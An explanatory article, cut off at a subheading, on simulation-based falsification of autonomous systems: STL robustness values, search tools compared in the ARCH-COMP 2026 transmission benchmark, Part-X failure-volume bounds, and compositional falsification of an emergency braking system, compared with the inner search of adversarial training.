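# Simulation-based falsification of autonomous systems, compared with the search inside adversarial training

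## Falsification and adversarial training as searches for the worst case

Simulation-based falsification tests autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and robots, by searching a computer simulation for a situation in which the system breaks a rule that its engineers wrote down beforehand. Adversarial training makes machine-learning models less sensitive to small input changes chosen to cause errors. At each step, the training algorithm searches for the change that raises the model's error most, and the model then learns from the changed input. Falsification came out of research on control software and adversarial training out of machine learning, so the two fields use different words for much the same thing. Both include a search for the worst case, and changing the sign of the quantity being optimized turns one search problem into the other.

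### A car, a pedestrian and a rule

A self-driving car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The car is a cyber-physical system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for any system in which software and physical parts interact over time. The *system under test* is the part whose failures the tester is looking for. It may be a single controller, a neural network or, as here, the car's complete driving software. A simulator computes moment by moment where the car and the pedestrian are, what the camera would show, and how the car moves once the software brakes. The simulation runs in a closed loop because braking changes the next camera image, which affects the next decision.

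The numbers and choices that fix one run are its *scenario parameters*, written θ. For the crossing, they might be when the pedestrian steps out, the walking speed, the car's initial speed and the time of day. The tester sets the range of each parameter, and all the allowed combinations form the set Θ. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, state two assumptions behind this set-up. First, the same θ must always produce the same run, so a simulator with random traffic qualifies only if the tester fixes the random seed or includes it in θ. Second, a finite list of numbers must be enough to specify a run, so an input that varies over time, such as the throttle, is represented as a curve through a few control points.

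The rule is called the *specification*. Writing it in a formal language rather than English leaves less room for ambiguity and lets a program score each run numerically. The usual choice for signals such as speed and distance is *signal temporal logic* (STL). In STL, the rule "the car stays at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian throughout the run" becomes □[0,T] (d ≥ 2.5), where the box means "always", the brackets give the time interval and d is the distance. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) uses the same formula, with 2 metres, for an automatic emergency braking system. STL can also require that something happens eventually. Such requirements need a time limit, because a finite run cannot show that a requirement with no deadline has been violated. In one example from Corso and colleagues, a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point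 in the next 100 seconds.

### The robustness value

A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" can't guide a search among safe runs, because it is the same whether the car missed the pedestrian by ten metres or by ten centimetres. The *robustness value*, ρ, replaces the verdict with a number that is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it, and whose size is the margin. The rules below, from Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, build up the value from the smallest parts of the formula.

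| Part of the specification | Its robustness value |
|---|---|
| a predicate, such as d ≥ 2.5 | the margin, d − 2.5 |
| not A | the value of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value that A takes in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest value that A takes in the interval |
| A until B | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value up to then; the largest of these results |

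An invented run with four recorded moments illustrates the rules. The second requirement in the table below is that the car slows to 1 metre per second or less at some point.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 9 | 6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Margin over 2.5 m | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Car's speed (m/s) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Margin under 1 m/s | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

For "always at least 2.5 metres away", ρ is the smallest distance margin, 0.6. For "eventually at or below 1 m/s", ρ is the largest speed margin, 1. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller value, 0.6, and joining them with "or" gives the larger, 1. The opposite of the speed requirement, "the car never slows to 1 m/s", has ρ = −1, and the run violates it. Suppose the pedestrian steps out half a second later and the distances become 9, 5.4, 2.1 and 3 metres. The smallest margin is then −0.4, so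 the car has come too close and the θ behind this run is a *counterexample*.

Donzé and colleagues prove two properties that make ρ trustworthy. The first is soundness, which means that a run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the run may do either. The second is that if a run has ρ = 0.6, every other run whose signals differ from it by less than 0.6 at every moment also satisfies the formula. This guarantee does not extend to nearby scenario parameters. In the example, a delay of half a second changed the third distance by a metre and put the run outside the range the guarantee covers.

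The value ρ has weaknesses as a guide for a search. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, the 0.6 above depends on the third moment alone, and a change that brought the car closer at the second moment would not change ρ. Taking minimums and maximums also gives ρ kinks, which cause problems for gradient methods. Several groups have therefore proposed smooth substitutes, but *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, by Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, shows that one published version is unsound. It can give a positive value to a run that breaks the rule, and so hide a counterexample that the search is meant to find.

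Differences in units also cause trouble. Suppose the specification also caps the engine speed, and the engine is 300 revolutions per minute below its cap. The "and" returns 0.6 because it is smaller than 300, even though the engine speed may be closer to violating its limit in practical terms. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a yearly competition between falsification tools, calls this the scale problem. One of the competing tools was designed largely to avoid it.

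### Falsification as minimisation

With a robustness value in hand, the search for a failure becomes an optimisation problem. *Falsification* is the task

find θ in Θ such that ρ(θ) < 0,

and the standard way to do it is to minimise ρ(θ) over Θ and stop as soon as the value turns negative. The true minimum is not needed, since any negative value is a failure. Nobody can write ρ(θ) down as a formula, because it depends on the driving software, the physics and the camera images all at once. The only way to learn its value at some θ is to run the simulation, and for this reason most of the field relies on *black-box search*, which works from inputs and outcomes alone.

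The loop is easiest to follow in S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox that Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented in 2011. A sampler proposes initial conditions and input signals. The simulator returns the resulting run, an analyser turns the run into a robustness value, and the sampler uses that value to choose its next proposal. In the demonstration, ten rooms shared four heaters, and no room was allowed to fall below its own limit, which was between 13 and 14.5 degrees. The search could vary fourteen numbers: ten starting temperatures between 17 and 18 degrees, and four control points for one input signal. It found a run that violated the requirement, with ρ = −0.429. If time runs out before the tool finds a violation, it reports the run with the lowest value so far, which can still point an engineer to a thin safety margin. Most of the computing time goes to the simulations, since the algorithm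 of Donzé and colleagues calculates robustness in time proportional to the number of recorded points.

A *search budget* therefore counts simulations. In the 2026 competition, each tool had up to 1,500 simulations per attempt and ten attempts per requirement, because most of the algorithms are randomized. Khandait and colleagues report every result alongside that of *uniform random sampling*, which draws θ evenly from Θ without using the results of earlier runs. If a search does no better than this baseline, the robustness value has not helped it.

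A counterexample proves that the simulated system can break the rule, and anyone can replay the run. A search that finds no counterexample is much less conclusive. Corso and colleagues allow a tester to call a system safe once an "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances has turned up no failure, but Chen and colleagues write that the absence of counterexamples "cannot and should not imply safety". Chen and colleagues are right as a matter of logic, because the lowest ρ found in 1,500 runs is only an upper limit on the lowest ρ that exists. Proving safety would take formal verification, which covers all possible runs at once. Abbas and colleagues point out that for hybrid automata, a standard mathematical model of software coupled to physics, no algorithm can answer even simple safety questions in every case.

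### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Falsification does not account for how probable a failure is. A search over the crossing might return a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a van just as low sun blinds the camera. This is a real violation, but perhaps no car will meet it in a century of driving. Corso and colleagues therefore separate falsification from two other tasks that need a probability model p(θ) of how often each scenario occurs, which comes from expert judgement or recorded data.

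*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the θ with the highest p(θ) among those with ρ(θ) < 0. One method minimises ρ until it finds a failure, then maximises p(θ) among the failures. At the crossing, this might lead from the sprinter to someone who walks out at an ordinary pace at dusk. An engineer can learn far more about what to fix from the second failure.

*Failure probability estimation* means finding the probability that ρ(θ) < 0 when θ follows p(θ). Certification depends on this probability, which is the hardest of the three to get by plain sampling. If one crossing in a million ends in a violation, a million random simulations will produce about one. Methods for rare events sample dangerous scenarios more often than they occur under p(θ), then correct the estimate for this. The estimate is only as accurate as p(θ), whereas a counterexample from falsification is valid whatever the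 probabilities are.

### Where the methods came from

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas introduced the robustness value for temporal logic in 2006 and developed it more fully in 2009. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) used it to steer a random walk over a system's inputs, and this work led to the toolbox S-TaLiRo. Alexandre Donzé's toolbox Breach also dates from 2010. It could compute robustness values, but according to Annapureddy and colleagues it could not yet falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, the block-diagram environment in which much of the car and aircraft industry designs its controllers. The survey by Corso and colleagues, published in a journal in 2021, brought these tools together with methods from path planning, reinforcement learning and rare-event statistics. Kochenderfer,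 Katz and colleagues have since written a textbook on the subject, *Algorithms for Validation*. Both early toolboxes are still in use. Several of the eight tools in the 2026 competition build on S-TaLiRo or Breach, and another is a Python rewrite of S-TaLiRo.

### The search inside adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights w of a model so that its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, becomes small on a set of examples. Each example is an input x with its correct label y. Models that do well by this measure often fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly on purpose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts from a precise statement of which alterations the model should withstand, for instance every change δ that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Call the set of allowed changes Δ. *Adversarial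 training* is then the problem

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss. The paper treats this as two nested problems, an inner maximisation that finds the worst change to each example and an outer minimisation that fits the weights to those worst cases. It traces the form back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald.

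The *inner solver* is the procedure that looks for δ. The fast gradient sign method, which Dreossi and colleagues describe, needs very little compute. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger solvers take several smaller steps. The training step then treats δ as a constant and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example.

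Now hold the weights fixed and take the loss to be −ρ. The largest value of −ρ is the smallest value of ρ with its sign changed, so the inner maximum becomes

maximum over δ in Δ of −ρ(δ) = −( minimum over δ in Δ of ρ(δ) ),

which is the falsification problem with δ in place of θ and Δ in place of Θ. The translation also works in the other direction. Dreossi and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and Wagner that tries to make a classifier give some chosen wrong label t. It drives down the highest score of any other label minus the score of t, and succeeds once that difference falls below zero. In the terms used above, the difference is the robustness value of the specification "the answer is not t". The usual training loss is a looser fit. It rises as the model becomes more wrong, but no fixed value of it marks the point where a right answer turns into a wrong one.

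The two searches have the same form but differ in practice. The inner solver in adversarial training can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number at once, because a neural network is differentiable from end to end. Most simulators don't provide gradients, so a falsifier has to use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. However, the falsifier usually has far fewer numbers to choose. The heating example has fourteen, while a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million. The falsifier's numbers also represent physical quantities, so an engineer can interpret a counterexample as a situation on the road.

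The two searches also differ in their computational demands. Adversarial training repeats its inner search thousands of times, once for every batch of examples, so each search can use only a few evaluations of the network. A falsifier searches once, but a single simulation of some industrial models takes hours, according to Khandait and colleagues. A falsifier may also stop at the first negative value, whereas the outer problem in adversarial training requires the true maximum. A weak inner search underestimates the loss and makes a fragile model look robust.

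The searches also differ in what they score. The inner solver scores one answer to one input, while a falsifier scores a whole run of a system, in which a wrong answer may do no harm. For this reason, Dreossi and colleagues argue that the search for bad inputs should target errors that violate a requirement on the whole vehicle, and that training should use what the search finds.

The largest difference is that adversarial training changes the model as it finds failures, while falsification keeps the system under test fixed and passes counterexamples to an engineer. Each discovery during adversarial training changes the weights, so the worst case changes too and the search has to start again. The same applies to a driving system retrained on its own counterexamples. It may pass every scenario the first search found and still fail in one that only a second search, run against the new version,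 would uncover.

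## The automatic transmission benchmark: how the tools search

The automatic transmission is the easiest to follow of the models used in the yearly ARCH-COMP competition. It simulates a car whose controller shifts between four gears. The tester controls two input signals, the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and may apply both at once. The simulator outputs the car's speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute, and the gear. The car always starts from rest, so the two input signals determine the whole run.

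The competition sets ten requirements for this model. The simplest, AT1, requires the speed to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Its robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds.

### From pedal movements to a list of numbers

A search chooses each pedal signal's values at a few control points, and interpolation fills in the rest. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) work through AT1 with seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, so θ is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car's speed peaks at 119.6 inside the 20-second window, so ρ is about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2, so ρ is about −0.2 and the list is a counterexample.

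The first list doesn't break the limit because its fourth throttle point, at 25 seconds, is zero. The interpolated throttle starts to fall after the third point, at about 17 seconds, and the lower throttle in the last three seconds of the window is enough to keep the car under 120. AT1 therefore fails only near one corner of Θ.

The competition has two rules for inputs. Under the free rule, each tool picks its own control points and interpolation. Under the constrained rule, both signals are step functions that may jump at most once every five seconds. The choice of rule can greatly affect the results. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it. According to Khandait and colleagues, uniform random sampling found a violation of AT51 in only one of ten trials with free inputs, but in all ten with constrained inputs, after 20.5 simulations on average.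 For AT52, the same requirement for second gear, it needed fewer simulations with free inputs (4.1) than with constrained ones (74.1).

*On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) compares families of input signals. Square waves in which only the pulse width of each signal could vary violated 33 of 44 specifications in every run, whichever of four search methods chose the widths. The paper also reports that varying only the period of such a wave is enough to violate a requirement on a steam condenser. No tool that tried the condenser in the 2026 competition found a violation. The comparison favors square waves a little, because they were inspired by a known counterexample for the condenser that switched back and forth between the extreme inputs. Even so, choosing a good family of inputs can clearly help more than choosing a good search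 method.

### How the tools choose the next simulation

*Uniform random sampling*, the baseline, uses only the sign of ρ. Suppose a share p of the allowed set Θ leads to failure. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the average wait for the first hit is 1/p simulations. If p is 1%, a hundred simulations succeed 63% of the time. If p is 0.01%, the competition's full budget of 1,500 succeeds only 14% of the time. On AT1, ten trials of 1,500 simulations found nothing. With 15,000 misses in a row, p is very likely below 0.02%.

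*Simulated annealing* starts from one θ, changes it slightly and simulates again. If ρ falls, the search moves to the new θ. If ρ rises by Δ, the search still moves with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts high and gradually drops. This lets the search leave a poor local minimum early on and settle into a good one later. The tool ATheNA uses this method, but it minimises a weighted average of ρ and a second score that engineers write by hand after studying the model. For AT1, the second score rewards high throttle over the first 17 seconds and light braking over the first 25, which nearly specifies a falsifying input. ATheNA still failed AT1 in all ten trials under both input rules, perhaps because small random changes seldom push so many numbers close to their limits at the same time.

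*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidate θ from a normal distribution, simulates each one and ranks them by ρ. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, stretches it along the directions in which they lie, and draws the next batch. The cross-entropy method, a relative of CMA-ES from rare-event statistics, also refits a distribution to its best samples. Both methods need ρ to vary between candidates, but on this model ρ is often the same for all of them.

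*Bayesian optimisation* uses more computation to choose each simulation so that it needs fewer of them. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts ρ at every untried θ and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It runs the next simulation where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high, then uses the result to improve the fit. The competition's version, ConBO-LS, tries to violate all of a model's requirements in one search, with a shared budget of 1,500 simulations. When it violates one requirement, it continues with the rest. It draws 100 points before its guided search begins, so an average well below 100 mostly measures this opening sample.

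*Surrogate loops* replace the simulator with a fast approximation, search the approximation, and check the result on the real model. ARIsTEO begins with one real simulation and fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from a few recent outputs and inputs. It searches this formula for a violation, then simulates the resulting input on the real model. If the real run satisfies the requirement, ARIsTEO refits the formula with the new data and searches again. The method was built for industrial models that take hours per simulation, where evaluating a formula thousands of times takes very little time by comparison.

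FlexiFal, described by Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, offers two kinds of surrogate. One is a neural network, which it can attack with the gradient methods used on image classifiers. In the competition it used the other, DTFal, which fits a decision tree:

1. Simulate a set of random inputs and compute ρ for each.
2. Fit a tree that predicts ρ from the control points. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs and predicts their average ρ.
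3. Take the leaves with a negative prediction or, if there are none, the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero.
4. Collect the conditions on the path from that leaf to the root, such as "first throttle value above 80 and first brake value below 20".
5. Simulate random inputs that meet these conditions. If none violates the requirement, add the new runs to the data and refit the tree.

The conditions in step 4 give an engineer a readable description of where the system fails. They also make it possible to find further counterexamples with few extra simulations. On an aircraft model, Kundu and colleagues needed 400 simulations to find one counterexample and 500 to find fifty. However, the team chose the number of opening simulations by trial and error, looking for the smallest number that worked, and the competition figures presumably leave out the simulations used for this tuning.

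*Reinforcement learning* treats a run as a series of decisions. In CRLFal, one neural network (the actor) takes the car's current outputs and picks the next throttle and brake values. The simulator advances, and a monitor scores how much the latest stretch of behaviour contributed to a violation. A second network (the critic) learns to predict the total score that will follow each action, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted totals. CRLFal gets feedback many times per simulation, while the other tools get one value of ρ at the end, but it needs a simulator that can provide outputs partway through a run.

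*A language model* proposes the inputs in GLLMPro. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness values of earlier runs. The model, an August 2025 version of GPT-5, replies with up to eight lists of control points and a short reason for each. A filter discards lists that break the input rules or repeat an earlier run. The simulator runs the rest, and their results go into the next prompt. Only the lists that reach the simulator count towards the budget.

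### The scale problem

Most of these methods depend on ρ, which can be a poor guide on this model. Requirement AT6a combines two signals with very different units. It requires that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A run violates it if the engine speed stays below 3,000 throughout but the car reaches 35 within the first 4 seconds.

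"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). Take a run in which the engine speed peaks at 3,400 and the car reaches 30. The engine is 400 over its limit, so −ρ(A) = 400. The car is 5 below its limit, so ρ(B) = 5. The result is

ρ = max(400, 5) = 400.

Now suppose another input brings the car to 34 with the same peak engine speed. The run is much closer to breaking the speed limit, but ρ is max(400, 1), which is still 400, so it does not reflect the progress. Only a lower engine speed reduces ρ, and the obvious way to lower it is to ease off the throttle, which also slows the car.

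Dividing each margin by its own limit turns the engine's 400 into 0.133 and the car's 5 into 0.143, so the car's speed now determines ρ. Such rescaling never changes the sign of ρ, so the same runs count as counterexamples, but it changes the direction of the search. No scaling is right for every run, because the smaller margin in an "or" never affects ρ.

Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, measured how much this can hinder the search. They ran CMA-ES on a requirement about engine speed from 50 random starting points, with 2,500 simulations each, and 12 runs found a counterexample. They then used "and" to add a second clause about the car's speed. The same counterexample still violated the combined requirement, but none of the 50 runs found it.

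ForeSee is the competition tool designed to avoid the problem. It treats the formula as a tree, with the connective ("or", in AT6a) at the root and the clauses below it. It follows one branch, measures that clause numerically and counts the other only as satisfied or violated, so it doesn't have to compare margins in different units. If it follows the speed clause of AT6a, the improvement from 30 to 34 reduces the margin from 5 to 1. It isn't known in advance which branch will lead to a falsifying input, so ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search. It tries a branch with a short run of CMA-ES, records the result, and then divides its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried.

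Requirements about gears are difficult for a different reason. The gear is always 1, 2, 3 or 4, so ρ takes only a few values and stays constant over large regions of Θ. On one requirement that combined gear and speed, Ernst and Fejlek found that CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because all neighbouring candidates had the same score. They propose ignoring ρ and searching for inputs that produce outputs unlike any seen so far.

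### Results of the 2026 competition

The table gives Khandait and colleagues' figures for the average number of simulations each tool needed with constrained inputs. Where a tool failed in some of its ten trials, the number of successes follows in brackets. A dash marks a missing entry. The CC requirements belong to another model, a line of five cars in which the search controls the first car and the others follow.

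| | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | 30.7 | – | 472.6 (8) | 1 | 1,131.7 (5) |
| AT52 | 74.1 | 8.5 | 30.9 | 13.2 | 75 | 51.2 | 13.5 | 67.8 |
| AT54 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 119 | 23.3 | 102.5 | 40.4 | 161 | 37.4 |
| AT6a | 156.6 | 269.9 | 130.9 | 33.8 | 228 | 108.2 | 30.7 | 304.5 |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 981.8 (4) | 293.6 (9) | 53.3 | 265 | 252.4 | 316.7 (9) | 782.2 (6) |
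| AT6abc | 149 | 568.3 (6) | 204.8 | 42.8 | 200 | 163.2 | 350.8 | 239.2 |
| CC1 | 16.4 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 5.1 | 192 | 38.8 | 2.4 | 18 |
| CC5 | 37.4 | 33.4 | 91.9 | 4.5 | 450 | 52.2 | 250.9 (7) | 32.2 |

The averages are meant to cover only successful trials, but the ones for ConBO-LS seem to include failed trials, counted at the full budget. ConBO-LS succeeded only once on CC4, so its mean and median there should be equal, but they are 1,387.3 and 1,500.

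Small differences between the tools may be due to chance. The number of simulations random sampling needs to find a first violation has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of ten trials has a standard error of nearly a third of that mean. On AT6a, ForeSee averaged 108 simulations and random sampling averaged 157, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance could not easily explain CRLFal's results on the AT6 group, where it averaged between 34 and 53 simulations and random sampling averaged between 149 and 472.

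Random sampling solved CC1, CC2, CC3 and CC5 in every trial, after between 12 and 37 simulations on average, so success on these four is weak evidence that a tool searches well. FlexiFal needed 192 simulations on CC1, largely because it builds a dataset before it starts searching. On AT6b, random sampling succeeded in all ten trials, ConBO-LS in six and ARIsTEO in four. The scale problem may explain this, since it misleads a search that follows ρ, and random sampling does not use ρ.

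Khandait and colleagues write that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others. CRLFal comes closest on the transmission model. It found violations of all ten requirements in every trial with a budget of only 100 simulations, and it beat random sampling on seven of them. But its team submitted results for only two of the competition's models, so its performance on the others is unknown.

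The verdict might have been different if FReaK had taken part in 2026, as it did in 2025. FReaK learns a surrogate that is linear in transformed coordinates, calculates which outputs the surrogate can reach, and solves for the input with the lowest ρ. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison of the 2025 results with free inputs, FReaK was the best tool on 20 of 21 requirements. It needed 4.8 simulations for AT1 and 45.1 for the steam condenser.

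### What a language model gains from familiar names

GLLMPro violated AT1 on its first simulation in all ten trials, whereas random sampling failed 15,000 times. A purely numerical search can't do this reliably because it has no information before the first run, but the language model can use the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed".

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much it helps to include the signal names and the formula in the prompt, using a similar tool of their own with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. When the prompt listed only numbered inputs, their ranges and the values of ρ, the tool needed 25.2 simulations on average for AT1 and failed in one trial of ten. When they added the signal names and the formula, it succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average. They could read the reasoning of a third model, which included the line "Need high throttle and low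 brake to exceed 120 speed."

The version without names also did far better than random sampling, probably because AT1 fails at an extreme setting of the pedals. Uniform sampling rarely puts several values near their limits at once, but it is easy to try the limits on purpose. With the ten control points described earlier, only the first four throttle values and the first two brake values affect the first 20 seconds. If all six must be at the correct end of their range, one corner in 64 violates AT1, and picking corners at random would take about 64 simulations.

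Ramezani and colleagues tested a search of this kind, which alternates between corners and random points without using ρ as a guide. With step-shaped inputs and three numbers per signal, it falsified 40 of their 44 specifications, while three guided methods each falsified 42 or 43. FalCAuN, a tool that learns a finite-state model of the system, also benefits from extreme values. It allows only three throttle settings and two brake settings, and it falsified AT1 in all ten trials with free inputs. Uniform sampling is therefore too weak a baseline for AT1, and a corner search would show more fairly what the language model adds.

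Another possible explanation is that the language models recall published material about the benchmark, but nobody has tested this. The benchmark has been public since 2015, and *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) prints the hand-written hints that ATheNA uses, including the one for AT1. The results on gears suggest that recall isn't the main explanation. The same list of hints contains a near-recipe for AT51 (throttle at 35%, then 0%, then 50%, with heavy braking), yet GLLMPro needed 36.4 simulations for it and random sampling only 20.5. For AT1, common sense about pedals is enough to explain the result. Testing the tools on a new car model with ordinary signal names and unpublished requirements would settle whether recall matters.

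Common sense helps less when the route to failure is not obvious. On AT54, which requires the car to stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average and random sampling needed 47.9. On AT6abc, which combines three requirements of the AT6a type, GLLMPro averaged 350.8 and random sampling 149. A few very long trials account for most of this second gap, since the medians were 140.5 and 125.

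Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran into the same limit on a controller that holds a magnet in the air and takes only a target position as input. Their tool, this time using a larger model, found a violation in one of ten trials of up to 100 simulations each. Random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average to violate this requirement, so by the formula above it would succeed within 100 simulations about 93% of the time.

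The competition counts simulations but not the time a tool takes to choose what to simulate. On the transmission model, this favours language models. The larger language model took 82 seconds per proposal, while the timings of Kundu and colleagues imply about 0.3 seconds per simulation. On comparable hardware, random sampling could run more than 250 simulations before the first proposal arrived. If each simulation took an hour, the 82 seconds would add little to the total time.

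### Checking Part-X's bounds against random sampling

A search that finds no violation doesn't show how much of Θ might still fail. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a family of algorithms meant to estimate this with probabilistic guarantees. Part-X divides Θ into boxes, fits a Gaussian process in each, and keeps dividing the boxes it can't yet classify as satisfying or violating the requirement. It then reports lower and upper bounds, at 95% confidence, on the failing volume, the share of Θ that violates the requirement.

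This share is p in the random-hit formula, so random sampling provides an independent check on it. For constrained inputs, the next table compares the share with estimates of p from random sampling. Each estimate is the number of hits divided by the number of random simulations, calculated from the competition's averages.

| Requirement | p estimated from random sampling | Part-X bounds |
|---|---|---|
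| AT1 | no hits; probably below 0.02% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AT52 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6a | 0.64% | 5.8% to 19.4% |
| CC1 | 6.1% | 28% to 89% |
| CCx | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |

The two methods agree on AT1 and AT54 and conflict on the other four, most clearly on AT52. If the failing volume there were zero, random sampling would have no chance of finding a violation, but it found one in each of its ten trials, after 74.1 simulations on average. Part-X's own trials also contradict its bounds, since all ten found a violation. On AT6a, the estimate is too high. A failing share of 5.8% would give random sampling a violation about every 17 simulations, but it needed 157.

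Rounding can't explain the zeros, because the competition report prints these bounds in scientific notation and lists others as small as 0.0027%. It's also unlikely that Part-X and random sampling searched different sets of inputs, which would change p, because failures seem to be about equally rare in both searches. Part-X found its first violation after 66.5 simulations on AT52, 153.7 on AT6a and 17.6 on CC1, compared with 74.1, 156.6 and 16.4 for random sampling.

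The most plausible cause is the way Part-X calculates the bounds. Its settings list 20 rounds of 500 evaluations for estimating the volume, or 10,000, while the whole search is limited to 2,000 simulations. The evaluations must therefore come from the fitted Gaussian processes. If so, the 95% covers only the uncertainty within the statistical model, not the possibility that the model represents the car inaccurately.

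Part-X's estimate for AT52 could easily be wrong, because Part-X assumes that ρ is locally continuous. A requirement about gears makes ρ flat over wide regions, with sudden jumps between them. A Gaussian process fitted to the same positive value at almost every point in a box will predict that value for the rest of the box with great confidence, and so miss a small pocket of failures. The results with free inputs fit this explanation, since AT52 then fails in roughly one random run in four, too often to miss, and the Part-X bounds of 18% to 90% contain that figure. For AT6a, a smooth curve fitted across the sharp edges of ρ might fall below zero over too much of Θ. A reporting error is also possible, and Khandait and colleagues do not analyze the bounds in depth.

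For failures as common as those of AT52, simple counting works better. Ten hits in about 741 random simulations give a 95% interval of roughly 0.65% to 2.3% for p, with no assumptions about the shape of ρ. Rarer failures require many more simulations. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 simulations without a single hit, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

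## An emergency braking system: which perception errors cause a collision

About ten numbers describe a run of the transmission benchmark, but a car with a camera also takes in images, and there are far too many possible images to search. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) addresses this problem by analysing the car and its image classifier separately and then combining the results.

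Their main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car depends on a camera and a neural network that decides whether an image shows a car. If the network detects one, the system goes into warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver doesn't, the system brakes. The group's papers give a minimum distance of 2 or 5 metres as an example specification, but the experiments required only that the car not hit the obstacle, so ρ is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run.

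The search covers the initial speed (0 to 40 mph), the initial distance (0 to 60 metres) and the image. An image has 1.8 million colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images. Nearly all of them look like noise, so random sampling would almost never produce a picture of a road.

Attacking the classifier alone would find errors quickly, but many of them would be harmless. If the classifier misses a vehicle 20 metres ahead, the radar still detects it. If the classifier misses one far away, the car may have time to recognise it in a later image.

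### Compositional falsification

The method first works out where the classifier's answer can make a difference, and then looks for errors there:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right. Simulate many combinations of initial speed and distance, and call the safe ones U⁺. This step needs no images.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong, and call the safe combinations U⁻.
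3. Remove U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the *region of uncertainty*, where the car is safe with perfect perception and collides without it.
4. Search for images that the real classifier gets wrong, using only scenes from this region.
5. Run the full simulation with each error. A collision is a counterexample. If there is none, update the region and continue.

Outside the region of uncertainty, the car either starts so fast and so close that it crashes even with perfect perception, or stops safely even if the classifier never recognises anything. The subtraction assumes that a classifier does no more harm if it is sometimes wrong than if it is always wrong. This assumption is reasonable if the classifier only triggers a warning, but may not hold for a controller that tracks objects from one image to the next.

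For step 4, the team pasted a car into a picture of a desert road and varied three numbers: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Random points in this space would leave clusters and gaps, so the team used *low-discrepancy sequences*, which spread points more evenly. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes, between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the volume. In one such sequence, the Halton sequence, the first coordinate comes from writing 1, 2, 3, 4 in binary (1, 10, 11, 100), reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, so each new point lands in a gap. Each further dimension uses a different prime number as its base. Testing a point requires running only the classifier, not the car simulation.

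### Errors that mattered and errors that did not

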